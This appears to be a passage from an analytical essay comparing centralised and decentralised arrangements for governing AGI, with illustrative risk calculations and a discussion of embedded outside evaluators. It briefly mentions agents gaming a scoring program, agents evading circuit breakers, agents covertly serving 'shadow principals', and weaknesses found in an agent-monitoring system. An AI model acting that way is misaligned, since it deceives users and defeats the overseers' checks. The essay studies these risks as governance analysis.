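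Duettmann hopes that AI will improve prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. AI forecasters can keep thousands of estimates up to date, which human forecasters don't have time to do. They add more when their errors are independent. If ten forecasters with independent errors are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, their average is typically wrong by about 3. But if all ten run on the same model, the average may be no better than any one of them. Markets also work badly for the worst outcomes, because nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

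Her list also includes specialised AI research assistants, which would leave people to decide what to study, and technologies that might improve human thinking, such as brain-computer interfaces. She considers these technologies the most speculative on the list.

### Making it possible to leave

Buterin's plan for defensive acceleration focuses on protection. In his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power", he also argued for forced diffusion of technology and interoperability. Both could stop a large organisation from getting far ahead of everyone else.

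Forced diffusion means making a leader share what it would rather keep. For example, a law could require developers to release each model after a fixed delay. If capability doubles every four months, a one-year delay leaves everyone else with at least an eighth of the leader's capability, and a four-month delay leaves them with at least half. The shorter delay limits the leader's power better, but it gives defenders less time to prepare before attackers have the same model. Lawmakers might want a short delay for translation and a very long one for virus design, but a general model is hard to divide this way.

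Interoperability means that one supplier's product works with another's. After three years, a personal agent might know a great deal about its user's health, finances and habits. If she can't take that knowledge with her, she has to start again with a new supplier, so she won't leave over a small price rise or a slightly worse service. A common file format could let her export the knowledge and switch in an afternoon, but a thief could also steal the exported file.

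Companies that profit from keeping their customers and their technology will rarely give up either voluntarily. Buterin's proposals therefore depend on governments strong enough to force the largest firms to do so.

### A personal agent for everyone

Zuckerberg's plan relies more on companies. In his essay for Meta, everyone has a personal agent that works around the clock on their health, finances, career and hobbies. Billions of people get a free version, and those who want more computing power bid for it in an auction. A private mode prevents even Meta from seeing the information the agent holds. The agent works toward its user's goals rather than Meta's, within legal and safety limits. Zuckerberg expects these agents to check one another as people and businesses do today, and he wants several laboratories whose models have different values.

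Zuckerberg illustrates the idea with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. This is persuasive for a simple dispute, where more work by the lawyer would add nothing. In a complicated case, a landlord who spends €10,000 on computing could still have a large advantage over a tenant who spends €10. The auction he describes directs computing power to what people find most valuable, but it measures value by what they can pay.

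Zuckerberg also argues that people won't trust agents with sensitive tasks unless the agents are aligned with them, and concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals. But people can only react to faults they notice. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", the developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent may serve alongside its user's. If an airline paid a commission and the agent chose a slightly worse flight for one booking in fifty as a result, it could keep its user's trust for years. Popularity is even weaker evidence about how the agent would behave if it had a chance to seize power, because ordinary use never tests that.

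The plan includes one limit on Zuckerberg. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. But he acknowledges that he controls the company, so a director who blocked an important release might soon lose their seat.

The Week's *Meta* collects press reactions from August 2026. Will Oremus of The Atlantic mocked the head of a $1.5 trillion company for presenting himself as a critic of corporate power. Dave Lee of Bloomberg thought Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one. Adam Thierer, writing in National Review, welcomed the optimism and preferred to deal with problems as they arise. Lee's accusation is a reason to doubt that Meta would keep sharing its models if it took the lead, though it doesn't refute the argument for wide access.

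### Agents that bargain

If most people had loyal agents, the agents could negotiate with each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. Bargaining with thousands of neighbours is too hard, so governments use blanket rules. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make such bargains easy enough to replace many of those rules. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

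One of his examples is a delivery truck that could take a short cut through a residential street. Each household's agent quotes a price for putting up with the fumes, and the truck's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour. Suppose thirty households ask for 10 cents each and the detour costs €4 (all prices here are invented). The truck's agent pays the €3 and the truck drives through. If a family whose child has asthma asks for €5, the truck takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero.

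Agents could also form coalitions quickly. Through their agents, ten thousand residents who would never meet could agree within moments on what a factory must pay them to increase its emissions. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) describes a similar vision in which agents negotiate for people and verify that others keep their agreements.

Easier bargaining also brings problems. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make it easier to search and make contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They leave open whether people would be better off overall. A reader of Krier's essay commented that effort can be a useful signal. A job application that took an evening to write showed real interest, but AI can now send customised applications to hundreds of employers.

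People can also hold out for more money. Suppose a developer needs the consent of 100 homeowners. Krier suggests that the owners form a club in which each privately enters the lowest price they would accept. Software then makes the developer a single offer, and every owner receives the same amount. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, but this is true only if no single owner can change the price. If all 100 must agree, the highest entry sets the price. If the owner with the highest minimum would accept €12,000 but enters €15,000, every owner receives €3,000 more, provided the developer still pays. If 90 owners are enough, one exaggeration hardly matters, but up to ten people could lose something they never agreed to sell.

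Krier's other remedy is a tax on whatever value an owner claims. At 1 per cent a year, an owner who claimed that a €500,000 house was worth €10 million would pay an extra €95,000 a year. That would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalise someone who sincerely didn't want to sell.

### Unequal starting points

The result of a bargain depends on who holds which rights at the start, even when bargaining is free and each party does the best it can. Suppose a factory gains €1,000 a year by making noise at night. A poor family next door could pay at most €200 a year to stop the noise, but would want €2,000 a year to accept it. If the family has a right to quiet, the factory won't pay enough to buy that right, and the nights stay quiet. If the factory has a right to make noise, the family can't afford to stop it, and the noise continues.

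Krier accepts this objection. He would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, agents could negotiate using one vote per person instead of money. Governments could provide agent vouchers so that everyone can afford a competent agent.

Vouchers would give the poor family a better negotiator but not more money to bid with. The gap in money between rich and poor could grow after AGI if wages fall and some people have little left to sell except their rights. A family that needed cash could sell its right to quiet permanently, and its children would have to live with the noise. Letting people lease such rights for a year, but not sell them, would prevent this, though it would also rule out some deals that both sides wanted.

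Krier's proposal also doesn't protect people from a government that breaks its promises, because no higher court can enforce a bargain with the state. He hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage cheating. He concedes that agents can't bargain with someone who wants to release a pathogen. The state, which he calls the "framework guarantor", would have to forbid such acts, enforce contracts and protect basic rights.

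### When the network itself becomes the AGI

So far each agent has belonged to somebody, and the network has only connected them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that AGI first appears as a property of the network, called patchwork AGI. One agent might divide up the work on a financial report, a second search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run the calculations. None of them could write the report alone. If the network could do this for nearly every kind of cognitive work, it would amount to AGI, even though no developer had built an AGI system.

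Tomašev and colleagues think economics favours this outcome, because a firm won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. It might also go unnoticed, since developers test models one at a time. The researchers suggest looking for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

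Aligning each agent would therefore not be enough. They propose several layers of protection, so that one can work where another fails. The main market rules are as follows:

- **Insulation.** Agents work in a controlled environment, and people approve actions with serious consequences outside it.
- **Identity.** Each agent has an identifier that nobody can forge, tied to a legally responsible owner. The rule also covers agents that other agents create.
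- **Deposits.** An agent puts up money before it takes on a risky task, and loses the money if it behaves maliciously or negligently.
- **Circuit breakers.** Sudden jumps in activity or in the use of resources trigger higher fees, then speed limits and finally a general halt.
- **Liability.** The law can treat a group of agents as a single entity, much as it holds a company responsible for what its staff do together.

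Some of these rules have practical limits. If people took one minute to approve each of a million actions a day, the market would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. Deposits may also have to be large. If an agent can gain €10,000 by cheating undetected and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the deposit has to exceed €40,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A large company could easily afford that, but a small one might not, so the rule could make the market more concentrated. Insurance could help small firms, provided that insurers could judge the risk.

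Agents may also learn to stay just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some triggers secret, which means everyone has to trust whoever sets them. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents can undercut careful ones unless customers pay more for certified safety.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch transactions more easily than thoughts. That advantage depends on whether the agents' important dealings are visible. But pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices, without exchanging messages. Many of the proposed safeguards also don't fully exist yet.

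### An AGI that nobody owns

Zuckerberg's agents would depend on large companies, and the markets in *Distributional AGI Safety* would depend on whoever ran them. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, wants no central owner. His system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that improve through trial and selection. It can run on a network of ordinary computers coordinated by blockchain software.

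He expects two safety benefits. Unlike with a language model, outsiders could read many of Hyperon's reasoning steps, so they could follow how the system changes itself. A stolen copy would also be less useful than ordinary stolen weights, because it would be cut off from the network's participants and fall behind as the network kept learning from them.

This is a better answer to misuse than simply releasing weights, but Goertzel admits that it is incomplete. Defenders have to guard against every dangerous skill, because an attacker needs to be ahead in only one. A system one-tenth as intelligent as the network might still be able to design a biological weapon, and a state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself.

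If AGI can run on scattered ordinary hardware, governments would also lose the ability to slow it down by monitoring large data centres. This loss is inevitable, as Goertzel believes, only if systems such as Hyperon can match the best models. In 2026 the leading models still come from companies with large data centres.

### Evidence from token votes and agent markets

Goertzel's third worry is that rich participants could take over the network's government. Blockchain organisations have already tried this form of government. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), members vote on proposals to spend shared money or change the software, usually with one vote per token, and can often delegate their votes. The paper lists concentrated ownership and low turnout among the main problems.

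Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, reported in 2022 that in several major organisations less than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. Low turnout concentrates power further. If only a tenth of the tokens are used in a vote, someone with 6 per cent of all tokens can decide the outcome alone.

Giving each person one vote would remove the advantage of wealth, but one person can open many accounts. The organisation would need a reliable way to tell people apart, and whoever ran that check could exclude opponents. Many organisations also vote on a separate website to save fees, so members rely on the leaders to honour the result.

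There is less evidence on markets run by AI agents. In late 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when searching was easy, but did worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. More capable agents may not have this bias. But as long as all agents share it, adding more of them won't correct it, and sellers will spend money on speed instead of quality.

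Agents can also organise in ways their owners didn't intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they tricked a scoring program. Neither case shows how AGI agents would behave under tested laws. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), which institutions such markets need is still an open question.

### The smallest adequate rule-maker

None of the main proposals works without some common authority, even those that aim to avoid central control.

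| Proposal | What it spreads | What still needs a common authority |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Access to personal agents | Laws, and control of dangerous materials |
| Buterin | Protective technology, and the leader's technology | Making the leader share |
| Krier | Bargaining | Starting rights, courts and absolute bans |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Work among specialised agents | The register, the circuit breakers and limits on monopoly |
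| Goertzel | Ownership and operation of AGI | Limits on what the network's majority can do |

Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises a similar argument by the writer Alex Chalmers that decentralisation works only within a framework that sets boundaries and allows intervention when things go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their own framework needs some central enforcement, which powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself could capture. The common authority should therefore have only as much power as its jobs require.

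One way to find that minimum is to ask whether a single party that refuses to join could defeat the rule. Twenty competing services can settle contract disputes, because customers can avoid a bad one. Twenty competing registers of dangerous agents would fail if even one accepted agents that the others had banned. By this test, the common authority needs only a few powers:

- to ban a short list of catastrophic uses, and to inspect the materials and large computing sites they require;
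- to make every register link powerful agents to a liable owner and recognise the others' bans;
- to make sure that some court can enforce contracts and liability against even the largest firm;
- to stop any party from gaining enough computing power to ignore the rules;
- to order a temporary halt in an emergency.

It wouldn't need to set prices, choose people's values, approve ordinary models or run a frontier system of its own. Local courts and competing auditors could do most of the daily work.

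Even these powers would be dangerous if one person held them. Suppose each body involved has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured and a separate 10 per cent chance of refusing to act when it should. The table compares three rules under these assumptions.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that captured bodies can act alone | Chance that refusals block a justified action |
|---|---|---|
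| The only one | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The three-of-five rule does well on both counts, and it still fits the definition of decentralised AGI because none of the five bodies can decide alone. Its advantage would shrink if they depended on the same government or used the same AI system for advice.

In January 2025 Buterin described an emergency power that is narrow in another way. He would use it only if liability rules proved too weak. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. One approval would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't shut down only a rival's chips. But any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. If each body had an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one captured body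 could do this. If two signatures were enough, the chance that captured bodies could stop the chips would fall to about 3 per cent, but stopping them in a real emergency would then require two bodies to refuse.

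## Putting the estimates together

Buterin's chip rule guards against one danger but increases exposure to another, and so do whole arrangements for controlling AGI. An analyst who has estimated each danger separately still has to combine the estimates.

The method is to multiply the chances of getting past each danger, and then to multiply the result by the value of the futures that remain:

(1 − takeover) × (1 − seizure) × (1 − misuse or war) × (1 − lost influence) × value

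The figure for each risk is the chance that it happens in futures that have avoided the earlier risks. The figure for a seizure of power, for example, covers only futures in which AI systems haven't already taken over. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Danger | One project | A few centres | Many centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| A small group seizes power | 25% | 8% | 3% |
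| Misuse or war | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| People slowly lose their influence | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| **Chance of getting past all four** | **59%** | **61%** | **50%** |

For the single project, multiplying the estimates gives 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.59. The first row depends mainly on how many aligned systems people need and how hard developers race. The second depends mainly on who could still refuse an order. The third depends on how quickly defences improve and power shifts, and the last on whether competitors accept common rules. A coalition would fall between the first two columns, depending on how well its other members could restrain the strongest one.

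### Which inputs change the ranking

| Change | One project | A few centres | Many centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 50% |
| One project's seizure risk falls to 10% | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| Racing raises the takeover risk for a few centres to 25% | 59% | 56% | 50% |
| Better defences cut misuse or war among many centres to 5% | 59% | 61% | 59% |
| The same, and common rules cut their loss of influence to 10% | 59% | 61% | 66% |
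| Alignment always works | 69% | 74% | 62% |

The single project ranks above the few centres if its seizure risk is below 22 per cent or if their risk of an AI takeover is above 21 per cent. Those two estimates deserve most of the analyst's time. Other estimates hardly affect the ranking; for example, if the single project eliminated misuse and war, it would gain less than two points and still come second.

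Many centres would be clearly better than few only with both better defences and common rules. Even perfect defences alone would raise the estimate for many centres to only 62 per cent, and they would probably raise the estimate for few centres too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to treating AGI as a race that somebody simply wins, because several dangers remain after a developer has aligned its system. In the last row of this example, the single project still has a 31 per cent chance of failure after solving alignment, and most of that risk comes from its own leaders.

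### What the futures are worth

So far, we have assumed that all surviving futures are equally valuable. If a surviving future with a few centres is worth 100, one with a single project would have to be worth about 104 for the two options to have equal expected value. With many centres, it would have to be worth about 123. A moderate preference for variety could therefore put many centres first, despite their lower chance of survival.

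On a demanding moral view, the differences between the arrangements could be much larger. Suppose the surviving futures are worth 10 under one project, 15 under a few centres and 25 under many, because more groups can trade. The expected values are then 5.9, 9.2 and 12.4, so many centres has the highest expected value even though it is the most likely to fail. If threats between groups reduce the value of its surviving futures from 25 to 15, its expected value falls to 7.4 and a few centres again has the highest.

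In the running example, the failures also have scores: 5 for an AI takeover, 10 for a permanently damaging war, and 20 for either rule by a small group or a permanent loss of influence. If surviving futures score 80, the three arrangements come to about 53, 53 and 45. But someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction should give it a negative score. If it scores −20, the totals are 44, 51 and 44. So the analyst has to decide how bad a dictatorship would be as well as estimate how likely it is, and people who agree on every probability may still score it differently.

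### Errors that can reverse the result

An analyst can easily count a danger twice. The seizure row already accounts for futures in which a tyrant takes over the single project, so the surviving futures are those in which the project's checks worked. Valuing these at 5 instead of 10 because a tyrant could be running them counts the danger of seizure again. Similarly, if the takeover row includes the danger of racing, taking off a few more points because the arrangement is "unstable" counts that danger twice.

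The risks are linked because an aligned AGI is more useful to someone seizing power, a dilemma that *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes. Lowering the takeover risk therefore raises the risk of a seizure. If better alignment research cut the single project's takeover risk from 15 to 5 per cent, the share of all its futures that end in a seizure would rise from 21 to 24 per cent, even if a seizure remained equally likely in the futures without a takeover.

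People also disagree about whether the dangers occur together. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts optimists' and pessimists' arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who thought the danger was human misuse because AI has no will of its own. Someone who holds that view has reason to set the first row to zero, but not to lower the other three.

Other risks rise and fall together. Suppose that, with many centres, the risks of misuse and loss of influence both depend on whether states agree on common rules, and there is an even chance that they do. Each risk is 5 per cent with rules and 35 per cent without, so both still average 20 per cent. The overall chance of survival is about 51 per cent, nearly the same as before, but it is 70 per cent with rules and 33 per cent without. Many centres are then the best of the three arrangements if states agree on rules and by far the worst if they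 don't, so the useful question is whether states are likely to agree.

The calculation also ignores how each arrangement might arise or change. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that one of the few centres defeats the rest, and that such a winner has a seizure risk of 40 per cent. The winner's chance of getting through would be 47 per cent, which lowers the figure for the few centres from 61 to 57 per cent. If the attempt to create the single project has a 10 per cent chance of starting a disastrous war, its figure falls from 59 to 53 per cent. If only one of these paths were included, the choice of path would determine which arrangement scored higher.

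Finally, a two-point lead means very little when both figures are guesses. Suppose the analyst thinks the single project's seizure risk could be anywhere from 15 to 35 per cent, and the few centres' takeover risk anywhere from 10 to 26. If every value in those ranges is equally likely, the few centres come out ahead about 65 per cent of the time. The analyst could fairly report this as "probably the few centres, with odds of about two to one", but not as "61 per cent against 59".

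### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming "pragmatic" measures against the risks.

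| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

Among the experts, 23.5 per cent named power centralisation as one of their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

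As the last column shows, experts expected pragmatic measures to remove more than half of the danger from racing, but only about two-fifths of the danger from power centralisation. If they are right, it is easier to regulate a race between several developers than to restrain one dominant developer, as Hadshar and Davidson suspected. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, because different experts rated the two risks and the uncertainty is wide. For power centralisation under current practices, it runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent.

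These percentages can't go straight into the first table. They cover the years to 2030, and a catastrophe can mean a million deaths, a collapse of democracy or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. "Power centralisation" also includes an unfair division of benefits, which is far more common than a coup. The experts were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. A reader also can't multiply the probabilities of the 24 risks together, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a joint probability and think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

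Most importantly, the experts gave each risk a single rating, rather than separate ratings for one project, a few centres and many centres. To fill in the table's columns, a survey would have to ask the same people how likely a seizure of power is under each arrangement, given that alignment works.

### Mixed arrangements

Some combinations of these options keep the low misuse risk of a single project and some of the protection that several centres offer against a seizure of power.

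| Arrangement | Risk it mainly lowers | Risk it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights with shared authority | Misuse, and seizure by one leader | Deadlock, or collusion among those who share authority |
| Delayed release | Misuse | Seizure during the delay |
| Outside evaluators in the laboratories | AI takeover, and secret preparations for a seizure | Leaks to rivals, and false reassurance |
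| Separated powers inside a project | Seizure | A slow response in an emergency |
| Concentration with a handover date | Early misuse and war | Seizure, if the holder refuses to hand over |

With closed weights and shared authority, outsiders can't copy the model, but no single party decides what it does. Forethought's researchers sketch two versions in their note on western AGI projects. In the first, a central project would be limited to initial training and safety tests, and would have to give several companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell. In the second, several projects would continue to compete, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. I expect the second version to be harder to subvert because it preserves more independent expertise.

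Sharing authority can also leave nobody in charge. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility spread over many parties may end up with none of them. Each party therefore needs a specific decision that it alone must approve, and a deadline for approving it.

Limited outside authority over a laboratory already exists. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the company restructure. One requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued the company in November 2026, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The ability to sue gives a state more than advisory power, but a lawsuit can take longer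 than an intelligence explosion.

Delayed release, which Zuckerberg proposes in a short form, lowers one risk but raises another. Suppose it cuts the risk of misuse or war among many centres from 20 to 8 per cent, but raises the seizure risk from 3 to 8 per cent because a few people have the best model to themselves during the delay. Survival then rises from 50 to 54 per cent. The gain disappears if the seizure risk reaches about 16 per cent, so somebody outside the laboratory, and preferably more than one person, should have access during the delay.

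Separating powers within a project addresses the risk of a power seizure. In the national project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, technical teams report dangerous capabilities to the leadership, the auditors and a risk-monitoring team at the same time, so no single recipient can bury a report. The teams must report at regular intervals, each time effective computing power rises by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. The thresholds for reporting are well below those for stopping.

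Dividing legal authority may not be enough, however. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) counts advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. This list is useful for checking whether a plan divides more than authority. For example, a board that can veto a training run has authority, but if the project's director controls the chips, the money and the information the board receives, the board may keep its veto only as long as the director tolerates it.

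### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluation moved fastest of the five arrangements in late 2026. In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Their promises are voluntary, like the audits in the White House accord. Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, investigate and tell the public.

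Publication was the hardest point. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still, on 5 October, seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

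| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's in risk assessment | Selected models, data and records for an agreed task |
| Conversations with staff | Open, except on customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
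| Length | Not fixed in the announcement's main terms | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

The OpenAI terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The most important check against a seizure of power is whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Thezvi welcomed the pilot but noted that none of the four assessments covers this.

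Anthropic's arrangements aren't all strict either. Its lowest tier of evaluators needs permission to publish. Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they do other significant business with.

Outside reviewers have nevertheless produced results that a company might not have published about itself. In May METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October METR reported a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. But outside reviewers have limited time and staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounted that the investigators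 of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

If evaluators removed a fifth of the takeover and seizure risks under both arrangements, the single project and the few centres would each have a 65 per cent chance of avoiding all four dangers. The few centres would lose their lead because the single project has more seizure risk to remove. But this assumes evaluators are equally effective under both arrangements, and a single project could dismiss its evaluators without losing customers to a competitor that kept them. Evaluators can also report only what they see, so the other checks on the leaders are still necessary.

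### Power with an expiry date

The most ambitious mixture is a single project that holds AGI through the dangerous early period and then hands control to several centres. Suppose its takeover risk is 15 per cent and its seizure risk before the deadline is 10 per cent. After the handover, the risk of misuse or war is 4 per cent, half the figure for starting with a few centres, because the most dangerous period has passed. The risk of losing influence is the same as with a few centres, 12 per cent. If the handover were certain, the chance of getting through would be 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.88, or 65 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for starting with a few centres.

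A refusal to hand over power is a seizure of power. If it counts as a complete failure, the handover has to be about 95 per cent likely to happen for this option to score as well as the few centres. The threshold calculated earlier for the coalition was only 78 per cent, because a refusal there still scored 40 points out of 100.

A promise alone won't make a handover that likely, because the project will be at its strongest on the day it has to give up control. It would help if the project's power ran out by default. For instance, the founders could hold keys that its chips need, and the keys could expire on the agreed date unless a majority renewed them. The leaders would then have to defy the other founders openly to stay in charge, whereas under an ordinary promise they could just let the date pass. This protection works only while the project can't build chips that need no keys, so the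 handover date has to come before it can.
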